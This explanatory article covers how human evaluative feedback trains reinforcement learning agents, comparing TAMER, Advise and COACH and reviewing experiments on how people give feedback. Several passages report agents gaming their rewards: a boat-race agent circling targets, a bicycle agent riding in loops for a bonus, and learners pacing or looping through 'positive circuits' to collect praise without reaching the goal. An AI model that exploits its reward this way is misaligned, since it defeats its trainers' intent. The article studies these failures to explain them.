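# How the size, timing and schedule of human feedback affect reinforcement learning agents

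## What is evaluative feedback, and what can a trainer vary about it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour in response to a numerical signal. An engineer usually writes the rule that produces this signal, but a person can instead supply the signal by watching the agent and marking what it does as good or bad. These marks are evaluative feedback, meaning that the person giving them, the trainer, judges the agent's behaviour but doesn't tell it what to do instead. The behaviour the trainer wants the agent to learn is called the target policy.

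*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of evaluative feedback. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible while avoiding green tiles. After every step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. The labels on one side described praise and treats, those on the other side described scolding and a mild electric shock, and zero was labelled "Do Nothing".

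### The vocabulary, on a grid of forty tiles

MacGlashan and colleagues enlarged the grid to eight tiles by five for their simulations, and this larger grid is a useful example for defining the terms. The dog starts at one end of an edge row, and the goal is at the other end, seven steps away, with six forbidden tiles in between.

A state is the situation the agent is in, here one of the 40 tiles. An action is a choice available in that state, here a step up, down, left or right. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a half-trained dog at the start might have probability 0.5 of stepping up and 0.5 of stepping right, onto the forbidden tiles. A reward is the number that follows a single step: +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for a forbidden tile, 0 for anything else. The return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. The discount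 factor, γ (gamma), sets how much less. At γ = 0.99, each further step of waiting multiplies a reward by 0.99. The shortest safe route takes nine steps, so its return is 5 × 0.99⁸, or about 4.61. Walking straight across the forbidden tiles takes seven steps but has a return of about −1.14.

Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the dog always finishes whichever route it has begun, Q at the start is 4.61 for stepping up and −1.14 for stepping right. V(s) is the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. For the dog that splits its choices evenly, V is 1.73. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, so it is +2.88 for stepping up and −2.88 for stepping right. The advantage changes as the agent's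 behaviour changes. Once the dog steps up nine times in ten, V is 4.04, so the advantage of stepping up falls to less than 0.6 and that of stepping right falls to −5.18.

A trainer using a slider doesn't calculate any of these quantities. A +20 given when the dog steps up could stand for a reward, something like Q, or an advantage, and learning algorithms treat it differently. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and Advise treats each signal as a judgment, which may be wrong, of whether the action was right.

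### Other ways of teaching the same dog

The trainer could also demonstrate the task by steering the dog to the goal by remote control. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) make their main distinction between demonstration, in which the teacher carries out the task, and advice, in which the teacher communicates without carrying it out. Their "advice" includes evaluative feedback. Within advice, they distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past actions, and evaluative feedback from corrective feedback, which also names the right action. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) use "advice" more narrowly, to mean suggesting an action when some condition holds ("if the next tile is green, go up"). This narrower sense is more useful for telling the methods apart.

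Demonstration and advice both require more of the teacher than evaluative feedback does. In Knox and Stone's example, few people can fly a helicopter by remote control, but many can see that it is flying badly. An adviser has to know what went wrong, while a trainer can often see that something did without being able to say what. According to the survey *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the trainer doesn't need to know the solution either, as long as they can assess the result of an action. But feedback also gives the agent less information. After a penalty for stepping right, the dog still doesn't know which of the three other steps is correct. The methods can be combined, and according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), adding feedback to a demonstration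 may help the agent perform better than the demonstrator.

In a comparison, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a set of such preferences as a partial ordering of trajectories, which are whole runs of states and actions. An ordering has no zero point, so it can place the nine-step route above the seven-step one without establishing that either is good. The choice alone also doesn't show how much better one route is. Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. They use them to fit a reward model, a second program that then gives an entire response a single score.

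The remaining alternative, the programmed reward function, is the easiest to confuse with feedback because both provide numbers. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) gives a simple example for a grid, with −1 for every time step and +1 at the goal. Reward functions are harder to write for richer tasks because the designer has to foresee what the agent might encounter. The survey describes an agent in a boat race that earned the most reward by hitting targets along the track, and so never raced to the finish. A trainer watching the boat could have objected immediately. The timing also differs. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) points out that in checkers the programmed reward is typically 0 until the game ends, whereas a trainer may scold a poor move at once because he or she can see where it leads.

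### What the trainer controls

A trainer can vary the feedback's sign, size, timing, and schedule over the course of training.

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a Nintendo Wii controller with settings for +1, +4 and −1. One of its tasks was to approach a pink ball from afar and back away from it when near. A trainer chooses the sign by, for example, giving −1 rather than +1 when the robot keeps rolling towards a ball it has already reached. The trainer also varied the size, giving +4 after the robot had followed the ball all the way to a cylinder and less for a routine good move. Presses in quick succession were added together, so a trainer could combine small values into a larger one. A trainer may not need such gradations, though. Knox and colleagues thought it enough to indicate accurately when things are generally good or bad.

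The timing of a reward can matter even when nobody is trying to teach anything. The psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons at fixed times, regardless of what they were doing, and individual birds developed odd routines: turning counterclockwise about the cage, tossing the head, hopping from side to side. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* recounts his explanation that the food strengthened whatever the bird happened to do just before the food arrived.

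To illustrate a schedule, Knox and colleagues imagine a dog that has to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the trainer rewards it for approaching the wall. Once the dog does this reliably, the trainer gives fewer and less emphatic rewards for approaching and saves the larger ones for a touch, then for a higher touch. The dog may therefore approach the wall in exactly the same way in week one and week three but be rewarded differently.

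### Where the strategies come from

Real animals have been trained like the imaginary dog, by successive approximation, which means rewarding a crude version of the wanted behaviour, then only better and better versions. Skinner set out the method in *The Behavior of Organisms* in 1938, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. Until then his apparatus had delivered the rewards. He and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak.

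*The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson) reports that the word "shaping" first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". To make a dog hold its head high, the article recommends sighting a horizontal line on the far wall and reinforcing the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once that happens often, the trainer picks a higher line. *LOOK* magazine doubted that it was so easy, and in 1952 it brought Skinner a Dalmatian, Agnes, and asked him to teach her to run up a wall. He did so in twenty minutes, having first paired the photographer's flash with cubes of beef so that he could mark the exact instant of a good jump with the flash and then give her the meat. Peterson cautions against reading too much into this, because Dalmatians jump anyway and the stripes that Skinner had taped to the wall as a gauge for himself probably gave Agnes something to aim at.

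Skinner's signal for Agnes had just two settings, flash or no flash. He did the teaching with the timing and with the rising standard. Later practice added more. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three strategies that trainers learn in behaviour analysis, the applied science that grew out of Skinner's work:

- Diminishing returns: the trainer praises a good action less as the agent adopts it.
- Differential feedback: the trainer scales praise or penalty to the degree of improvement or deterioration.
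- Policy shaping: the trainer praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and penalises it afterwards.

All of them are policy-dependent: the size or sign of the feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving as well as on the action being judged. MacGlashan and colleagues trace them to the reinforcement schedules of behaviour analysis, which are rules for when and how reinforcement is given, and cite a single textbook for this, Raymond Miltenberger's *Behavior Modification*. The story of Agnes partly supports this origin. She stopped getting meat for a low jump once she could manage a higher one, but in Peterson's account nobody scolded her for jumping low. Policy shaping adds a penalty that Skinner did not use that day. The name "policy shaping" can also cause confusion, because Griffith and colleagues used it in 2013 for Advise, an algorithm for learning from feedback rather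 than a way of giving it.

### Two meanings of "shaping"

Skinner, like Knox and Stone, uses "shaping" to mean training by successive approximation. In most of the reinforcement learning literature, shaping means adding a bonus to a programmed reward to speed up learning. If R is the programmed reward and F is the bonus, the agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it by R alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard cautionary example, an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent got a bonus for progress, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

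Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures in reward shaping to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a higher number for tiles closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With a fixed potential, this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is a cancellation. Over a whole run the discounted bonuses add up to

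[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except that of the starting state. If the potential is zero once the task is over, the total is −Φ(s₀) whichever way the agent went. All routes from the same start collect the same bonus, so the best route remains the best. Put in terms of the earlier quantities, Q shifts by the same amount for every action in a state, and the advantages stay where they were. The condition is necessary as well: any other addition may lead to a worse policy, according to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, unless one assumes more about the task.

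Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one without the bonus whose initial Q-values are set from the potential Φ. The bonus therefore acts like a different starting point for learning and does not change which policies are optimal. It is not guaranteed to speed up learning, which depends on how well the designer chose Φ.

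Unlike a potential-based bonus, ordinary praise can reward a dog for pacing back and forth. Suppose the dog moves from a tile of potential 3 to one of potential 4. At γ = 0.99 it gains a potential-based bonus of 0.96, and it loses 1.03 if it steps back, so pacing gains it nothing. Suppose instead that a trainer says "good dog" (+1) for each step towards the goal and stays silent when the dog steps back. Pacing then earns +1 on every second step. For an agent that maximises its return, pacing forever is worth about 50, ten times the +5 at the goal. A loop of behaviour that earns net praise each time round is called a positive circuit. To meet the condition, the trainer would have to take back at every backward step as much as they gave for the forward one, and people who mean "that was good" have no reason to do that.

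Knox and colleagues give two further reasons against treating a person as part of a fixed reward function. Feedback arrives late, so it depends on earlier states and actions as well as the latest move, and the trainer's standards shift as the agent improves. The shifting standards are perhaps the lesser obstacle, since Bahrpeyma reports that later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. Much live training also has no programmed reward. TAMER omits it so that the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour, and the theorem about preserving the optimal policy for R then does not apply.

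### Two meanings of a "delayed penalty"

A penalty can reach the agent late because the trainer is slow to react. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual lag between an event and a person's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so by the time a −1 arrived it had taken between six and twenty-four further actions, and the penalty could be wrongly attributed to any of them. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions a signal refers to. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that this is complicated by the fact that the trainer may have had one moment in mind or an entire sequence. The virtual dog on the tiles avoided this difficulty because it took one step at a time and the participant responded to each.

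A penalty can also come late because the trainer has held it back until a later stage of training. Suppose the dog has been trampling the green tiles and one day takes a detour, first a step left, then up and around. The trainer praises the detour because it is an improvement, though not the shortest safe route. Some days later, when the dog habitually keeps off the green, the trainer starts to penalise that first step left the instant it happens. Shifting the signal back by a few actions, which is a sensible way to correct for a trainer's slow reactions, would here assign the penalty to the wrong step. The agent's difficulty is that the same step from the same tile used to earn +20 and now earns −20, and an agent that simply averaged the two would conclude that the step does not matter.

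## What do different learning algorithms take feedback to mean?

An agent that averages +20 and −20 to zero treats them as two measurements of one fixed quantity. This is correct if the trainer is rating the step itself, but wrong if the trainer is comparing the step with what the dog usually does. The numbers look the same either way, so every learning algorithm, including TAMER, Advise and COACH, has a built-in assumption about what they mean. Q-learning, for example, treats feedback as a reward to accumulate.

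To compare these, take an untrained dog on the start tile of the forty-tile grid. It is equally likely to step up, down, left or right. It steps up, and the trainer gives +1.

### Q-learning: a reward to accumulate

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for programmed rewards. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every action in every state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. All entries start at zero. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives feedback f, the entry changes by

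ΔQ(s,a) = α[f + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The first two terms in the bracket are a new estimate of the return, made up of the feedback just received and the discounted value of the best next action. The rule moves the old entry part of the way towards this estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far. With the settings that MacGlashan and colleagues used, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the +1 raises the entry for stepping up from 0 to 0.2. The other three entries stay at 0. The agent always takes the action with the highest entry, so the dog will step up the next time it is on this tile.

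This requires the trainer to give feedback in such a way that no unwanted behaviour earns a higher total than the target policy. Trainers sometimes manage this. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that counted a person's signals as rewards of +0.5 or −0.5 and silence as 0. The system learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones from inconsistent feedback.

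### TAMER: a label of the action's quality

Knox and Stone designed TAMER on the premise that the trainer has already looked ahead, so the agent doesn't have to work out an action's later effects by adding up later feedback. It only has to predict the trainer's reaction to each action and choose the best. If Ĥ(s,a) is the prediction, their 2009 rule in its simplest form is

ΔĤ(s,a) = α[f − Ĥ(s,a)].

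The term in brackets is the prediction error, the feedback received minus the feedback predicted. With α = 0.2, the +1 for stepping up raises that action's prediction from 0 to 0.2, as in Q-learning, and a second +1 would raise either the prediction or the Q-value to 0.36. If the trainer keeps giving +1, the prediction approaches 1 and stays there.

This turns the agent's task into supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the actions in each state correctly. Knox and Stone also found that the agent usually needed no random exploration, because penalties lower the prediction for a bad action until another action's prediction is higher.

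Nine trainers taught TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, the trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they learned nothing in the first 500 games. Tetris suits TAMER's premise well because the agent made less than one move per second, so trainers could respond to each move, and because a player can often see at a glance whether a piece is in a bad place.

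The two algorithms give different results once the next state has a nonzero value. Suppose the trainer has already praised the dog once for stepping up from the tile above the start, so the best entry there is 0.2. The dog now steps up from the start tile for the first time and receives +1. TAMER's prediction rises to 0.2 as before. Q-learning's entry rises to 0.2 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.24, because it includes a share of the next tile's value. If the trainer had stayed silent, TAMER would have changed nothing, while Q-learning would still have raised the entry to 0.04.

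The gap becomes large with more praise. If the trainer gives +1 for each of the nine steps of the safe route, TAMER's prediction for each step approaches 1. For an agent that counts future praise, walking the route once is worth 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁸, or about 8.65, from the first tile, but only 1 from the last. Positive circuits arise because reaching the goal ends the praise.

### Advise: a fallible vote

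In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed Advise, which ignores the size of a signal and records only "right" or "wrong". They assume that the trainer knows the correct action but that some labels go astray before they reach the agent. The consistency, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal, judged by its own labels alone, is then

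C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

This is Bayes' rule, with even odds before any labels arrive. A "right" label has probability C if the action is optimal and 1 − C if it isn't, so a "right" and a "wrong" label cancel out. At C = 0.8, three more "right" than "wrong" labels give a 0.98 probability that the action is optimal. At C = 0.55, the same labels give 0.65, and at C = 0.5 they carry no information.

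Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has only one optimal action, so that a vote for one action counts against the rest. The weight of an action becomes

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities, a step the printed formula omits. For the dog at C = 0.8, the single "right" feedback gives stepping up a weight of 0.8 and each of the other three steps a weight of 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.57 for up and 0.14 for each of the others.

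Advise works alongside an agent that also learns from a programmed reward, and it multiplies the action probabilities from the trainer's feedback by those from the agent's own experience. Suppose the agent's experience gives stepping right a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three steps 0.2. Multiplying these by the probabilities from the trainer's vote for up, then rescaling, gives 0.5 for up, 0.25 for right and 0.125 for each of the other two. One label is enough to override this mild preference, and the agent would need stronger evidence from its own experience to keep favouring right.

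Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher and small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger to compare Advise with three methods that first convert each label into a number. They scored each method by its gain over an agent without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With perfect feedback after every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. Across eight tests, most of them with missing or wrong labels, Advise came first in six. Its lowest score was −0.01, compared with −0.47 for adding the feedback to the reward.

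The comparison favoured Advise by giving its formula the true value of C, which nobody knows for a human trainer. Griffith and colleagues tuned the rival methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They acknowledge that other settings might have done better.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* groups Advise with the methods that treat feedback as reward, although Griffith and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. Advise's formula supports their position because it doesn't add up feedback over a run, and a vote about one tile has no effect on the tile before it.

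### COACH: an estimate of the advantage

COACH has no table of values or predictions. It keeps a preference θ(s,a) for each action and changes the policy directly. In the version that MacGlashan and colleagues simulated, the preferences determine the policy by

π(s,a) = e^θ(s,a) / Σ e^θ(s,b),

where the sum is over all actions b in the state. With all preferences at zero, each of the dog's four steps has probability 0.25. After feedback f on action a, the preferences change by

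Δθ = α ∇π(s,a) f / π(s,a).

The gradient, ∇π(s,a), gives the rate at which the probability of the chosen action changes with each preference. For stepping up, this is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for its own preference and −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625 for each of the others. Dividing these by the probability of stepping up, 0.25, gives 0.75 and −0.25. MacGlashan and colleagues used α = 0.05 for COACH, so feedback of +1 raises the preference for up by 0.0375 and lowers each of the others by 0.0125. The probability of stepping up rises from 0.25 to just under 0.26.

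| Algorithm | What a single +1 changes | Probability of stepping up next time |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimated return: 0 to 0.2 | 1 |
| TAMER (2009 rule) | Predicted feedback: 0 to 0.2 | 1 |
| Advise, C = 0.8, trainer's vote alone | Net votes: 0 to 1 | 0.57 |
| COACH | Preference for up: 0 to 0.0375; for the others: 0 to −0.0125 | 0.26 |

The last column depends partly on settings. COACH would change its behavior faster with a higher learning rate, and TAMER would choose the praised action less consistently with some random exploration. The effect of continued praise is more revealing. TAMER's prediction levels off at 1, while under COACH every further +1 raises the preference for stepping up again, although by less as the probability nears 1. The COACH rule never subtracts the agent's expected feedback from the feedback it received, so it relies on the trainer to make that comparison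 before giving feedback.

### The convergence condition

The COACH rule comes from policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. If ρ is the expected return from the start, that direction is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a),

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and Q refers to the agent's current policy. The agent can't compute this sum, but it can sample from it by acting. Multiplying and dividing the inner sum by π(s,a) gives

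Σₐ π(s,a) × [∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)] × Q(s,a),

which is the average of [∇π / π] × Q over the actions the agent actually takes. Each step therefore supplies one sample that is correct on average, and if f stands in for Q, the sample is the COACH update. Dividing by π(s,a) makes up for the fact that the agent samples its rare actions rarely.

The feedback doesn't have to equal Q. Suppose the trainer subtracts some amount v(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. This changes the inner sum by

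−v(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) = −v(s) ∇ Σₐ π(s,a) = −v(s) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The condition for convergence is therefore

E[f] = Q(s,a) − v(s),

where E[f] is the average feedback the trainer gives for that action in that state. Choosing v(s) = V(s) makes the right-hand side the advantage. Under this condition COACH converges to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve, although a very different policy might be better.

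The condition concerns only the average, so a trainer could satisfy it with +1 and −1 buttons instead of a finely graded slider, by pressing them more often when the advantage was larger. Multiplying all feedback by the same positive constant is also harmless, since it has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

The condition is harder to meet because Q and V depend on the agent's policy, which the trainer can't see. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner, and say that in practice the trainer estimates the policy by watching. Some errors in this estimate don't matter. A trainer who misjudges how often the dog steps up from the start tile gets V wrong there, but the error cancels if the trainer judges all four steps against that same V.

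Errors about what the dog will do next don't cancel out. Stepping up from the start has a return of 4.61 if the dog then finishes the safe route. If the dog turns right and drops back onto the forbidden tiles, the return is −1.12, hardly better than the −1.14 for walking straight across them. A trainer who strongly praises the step because it begins the correct route is judging it by the target policy, but the condition requires judging it by what this dog will do afterwards. COACH may still learn from such praise, but the guarantee no longer applies.

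### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues tested how much the assumptions matter by giving Q-learning, TAMER and COACH three kinds of simulated feedback on the 8 by 5 grid. Task feedback was the grid's programmed reward. Action feedback added +1 whenever the agent's action matched an optimal policy. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage, calculated from the task reward and the learner's current policy. They ran each combination 99 times for 100 episodes, cut off any episode that reached 1,000 steps, and reported the median number of steps to the goal.

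| | Task feedback | Action feedback | Improvement feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned fastest | Failed, because it avoided ending the episode | Floundered for most of the training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Best, slightly ahead of COACH | Very poor for about 10 episodes, then a median close to COACH's; 29% of runs timed out in every episode |
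| COACH | Poor at first setting, reasonable with an eligibility trace | Learned well | Best |

TAMER fails to learn from task feedback because nearly every step has the same label, 0, whether it leads towards the goal or away from it. COACH had the same difficulty when each signal affected only the latest action. MacGlashan and colleagues added an eligibility trace, a decaying record of recent actions that lets one signal affect several of them. With a decay of 0.9 per step, the +5 at the end of a nine-step route reaches the first step at 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its strength. With the trace, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, although more slowly than Q-learning.

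The failures under improvement feedback may be due as much to how the agents chose actions as to how they interpreted the feedback. Q-learning always took the action with the highest entry. When an agent always takes the same action in a state, V equals the Q of that action and the advantage is 0, so improvement feedback gives no information about whether the action is good or bad. COACH chose actions at random according to its probabilities, so its usual actions kept receiving informative feedback until it had nearly settled on one.

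MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH learns robustly from several kinds of feedback. The results support this, though COACH needed a different setting for task feedback. They don't show which algorithm suits people best, because each kind of feedback matched one learner's assumption, and each learner did best with its own kind. No person calculates an exact advantage after every step, without delay or error. The paper's robot experiments used a human trainer, but the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used strategies that fit COACH.

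The choice of measure also affects how well an algorithm appears to perform. If the measure is the number of steps to the goal, a dog that crosses six forbidden tiles and arrives in seven steps scores better than one that takes the safe route in nine. The median also hides failures, since TAMER's median looked close to COACH's even though 29% of TAMER's runs never reached the goal.

There is a further problem with the TAMER results. The rule that MacGlashan and colleagues print for TAMER is

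ΔR(s,a) = αf,

where R(s,a) is the predicted feedback. Knox and Stone's 2009 rule uses the prediction error, f − R(s,a), in place of f. MacGlashan and colleagues describe their version as simplified, but the only simplification they mention is that each signal applies to the last action alone.

The printed rule adds feedback up, while the 2009 rule tracks its recent level. After fifty signals of +1 at α = 0.2, the printed rule gives a value of 10, and fifty penalties of −1 are needed to return it to zero. Under the 2009 rule, the value is just below 1, and the fourth penalty makes it negative. An agent that adds up feedback keeps good habits after the praise fades, but it is also slow to drop a habit that the trainer once rewarded and now punishes.

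It isn't clear how this affected the 29%. The equation could be a misprint for the 2009 rule, because the same paper's explanation of how TAMER unlearned a behaviour on the robot requires a prediction error. Under the printed rule, a positive signal can never lower a value. But if the simulation ran the printed rule, the failures came from a different algorithm than the one Knox and Stone proposed.

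### Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

Both algorithms originally relied on tables or hand-designed features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced these with a neural network that predicts feedback from video game pixels. The network is trained to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual feedback, with more weight on actions the trainer probably meant. Following the gradient of a squared error means correcting by the prediction error, so Deep TAMER keeps the 2009 rule. To get by with little feedback, Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network to compress game images, and stored past feedback so the agent could learn from it repeatedly. With 15 minutes of feedback, their agents played Atari Bowling better than people did. Agents that learned from the game score alone had reached 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

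Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did the same for COACH. In Deep COACH, feedback of −1, 0 or 1 replaces the advantage in the policy gradient, so each signal gives a direction but no size. They added a term that discourages the network from assigning too much probability to any one action, so that a few signals can visibly change the agent's behaviour. Without this term, the original COACH sometimes kept repeating one action no matter how much feedback it received.

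Two of the paper's authors trained agents in Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but it needed much more feedback before its behaviour began to change, and it stopped often while patrolling. Both trainers were experts and there were three to five trials per task, so the results show that Deep COACH can work but are weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

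Deep COACH also departs from the theory behind COACH. The agent takes its most probable action instead of choosing at random, because trainers found random behaviour hard to judge. It also stores and reuses feedback. Arumugam and colleagues correct for the change in the action's probability since the trainer gave the signal, but they don't change the signal. A +1 that meant "better than what you usually do" in the second minute still counts as +1 in the twelfth, when the action may have become what the agent usually does.

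Bahrpeyma's 2026 review still uses Advise, COACH and Deep TAMER as representative methods for learning from a trainer's feedback. It classes Deep TAMER as a method that replaces the reward, and Advise and COACH as methods that guide the policy directly. It attributes a formal guarantee only to COACH, and that guarantee is limited to local convergence. The review also extends the idea of policy-dependent feedback to language models. When developers repeatedly collect new preferences on a model's latest responses and update the reward model, those preferences depend on the policy that produced the responses.

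## How do people actually give feedback?

TAMER needs a trainer who rates an action the same way whatever the agent did before, and COACH needs one who compares the action with the agent's usual behaviour. Real trainers do some of both. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people believed they were training a simulated dog, but the experimenters had fixed its behaviour in advance.

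### The same step, praised or penalised

MacGlashan and colleagues ran one of these experiments with the virtual dog and the slider from −50 to 50. They told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. An alright dog also avoided the green tiles, but first took an unnecessary step to the left.

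Each participant then watched three runs from the same starting tile and gave feedback after every step. In the first two runs, one group saw a bad dog (the improving condition), another saw an alright dog (steady) and the third saw a good dog (degrading). In the third run, all three groups saw an alright dog. They therefore judged the same step to the left at the start of that run, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

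| Condition | First two runs | Mean feedback on the step left | Median | Exact advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Large and positive |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | Slightly negative |

On average, participants praised the step if the dog had been trampling the green tiles and penalised it otherwise. The improving group's feedback differed significantly from that of each other group, while the steady and degrading groups didn't differ detectably from each other. At least half of the improving group gave 24 or more, but a minority were far harsher and pulled the mean well below that.

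The sign of the feedback therefore depended on the dog's earlier behavior, which contradicts the assumption that each action has one fixed rating. But the last column of the table shows that participants weren't giving an exact advantage either. The steady dog's habitual step has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave it −18.3.

The size of the feedback doesn't match the advantage either. Using the returns from the forty-tile grid, and assuming the detour adds two steps to the shortest safe route, the detour would have a return of 4.52, compared with 4.61 for the good dog's route and −1.14 for the bad dog's. The step left would have an advantage of +5.66 for a dog that used to be bad and only −0.09 for one that used to be good. Participants penalised the steady dog at least as much as the degrading one. They seem to have compared the dog with the target policy, but made an exception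 for a dog that had just stopped doing something worse.

These results may still be compatible with COACH, whose convergence condition lets the trainer subtract any amount from Q as long as the amount is the same for every action in a given state. A trainer who measures every step against the best one, and so never gives more than zero, could satisfy this condition. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues would have needed feedback on several steps from the same tile, but they analysed only one step. They also don't report how many people took part.

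### Incentive or message?

A trainer who gives a dog a biscuit for stepping in a particular direction may intend it as an incentive to step that way again, or as a message that the step was correct. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) investigated which of these people intend. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the 2015 data and added experiments.

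If the dog has only one choice to make, both hypotheses predict that the trainer will praise the right choice. Their predictions differ when the task has several steps. A trainer who uses feedback as an incentive has to avoid positive circuits, but one who uses it to communicate can praise every correct step and expect the dog to work out the target policy.

Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to go up twice and then right twice to reach a house, staying on a path and out of the four garden tiles. Suppose the trainer gives +0.5 for each correct step and −0.5 for each wrong one. The dog could go up twice and right once, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. It would get +0.5 four times, including once for leaving the garden, and −0.5 twice, so it would gain 1 on every lap without having to enter the house. The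 trainer could remove this gain by praising the early steps less or by penalising the wrong ones more.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves, covering every possible step on the grid. A different dog made each move, so no dog had made an earlier one. Participants rated each move on a slider from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding and praise at the halfway points. The loop just described earned an average of +1.20 per lap. Ho and colleagues also asked what a dog would put up with in return for praise, and 35 of the 39 participants thought it would accept two scoldings for four praises. Given such answers, 36 of the 39 had made at least one circuit worthwhile for the dog.

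Fifteen participants mostly praised correct steps and penalised incorrect ones, as the message hypothesis predicts. Another sixteen praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. This creates an even simpler circuit, since the dog can earn praise by pacing back and forth on the path. In the 2015 analysis, Ho and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward maximiser.

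The labels on the slider might have encouraged people to think of feedback as communication, since scolding and praise are usually spoken. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half used a scale with only physical signals (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and half used a scale with only verbal ones. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale.

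Three more experiments, each with 180 people, tested whether trainers change their feedback when a learner starts to exploit it. This time the learner actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward, and two treated each signal as evidence about the target policy. Each participant had ten simulated days, of up to ten steps each, to train the dog. Participants taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the dog into the house when the algorithm treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise.

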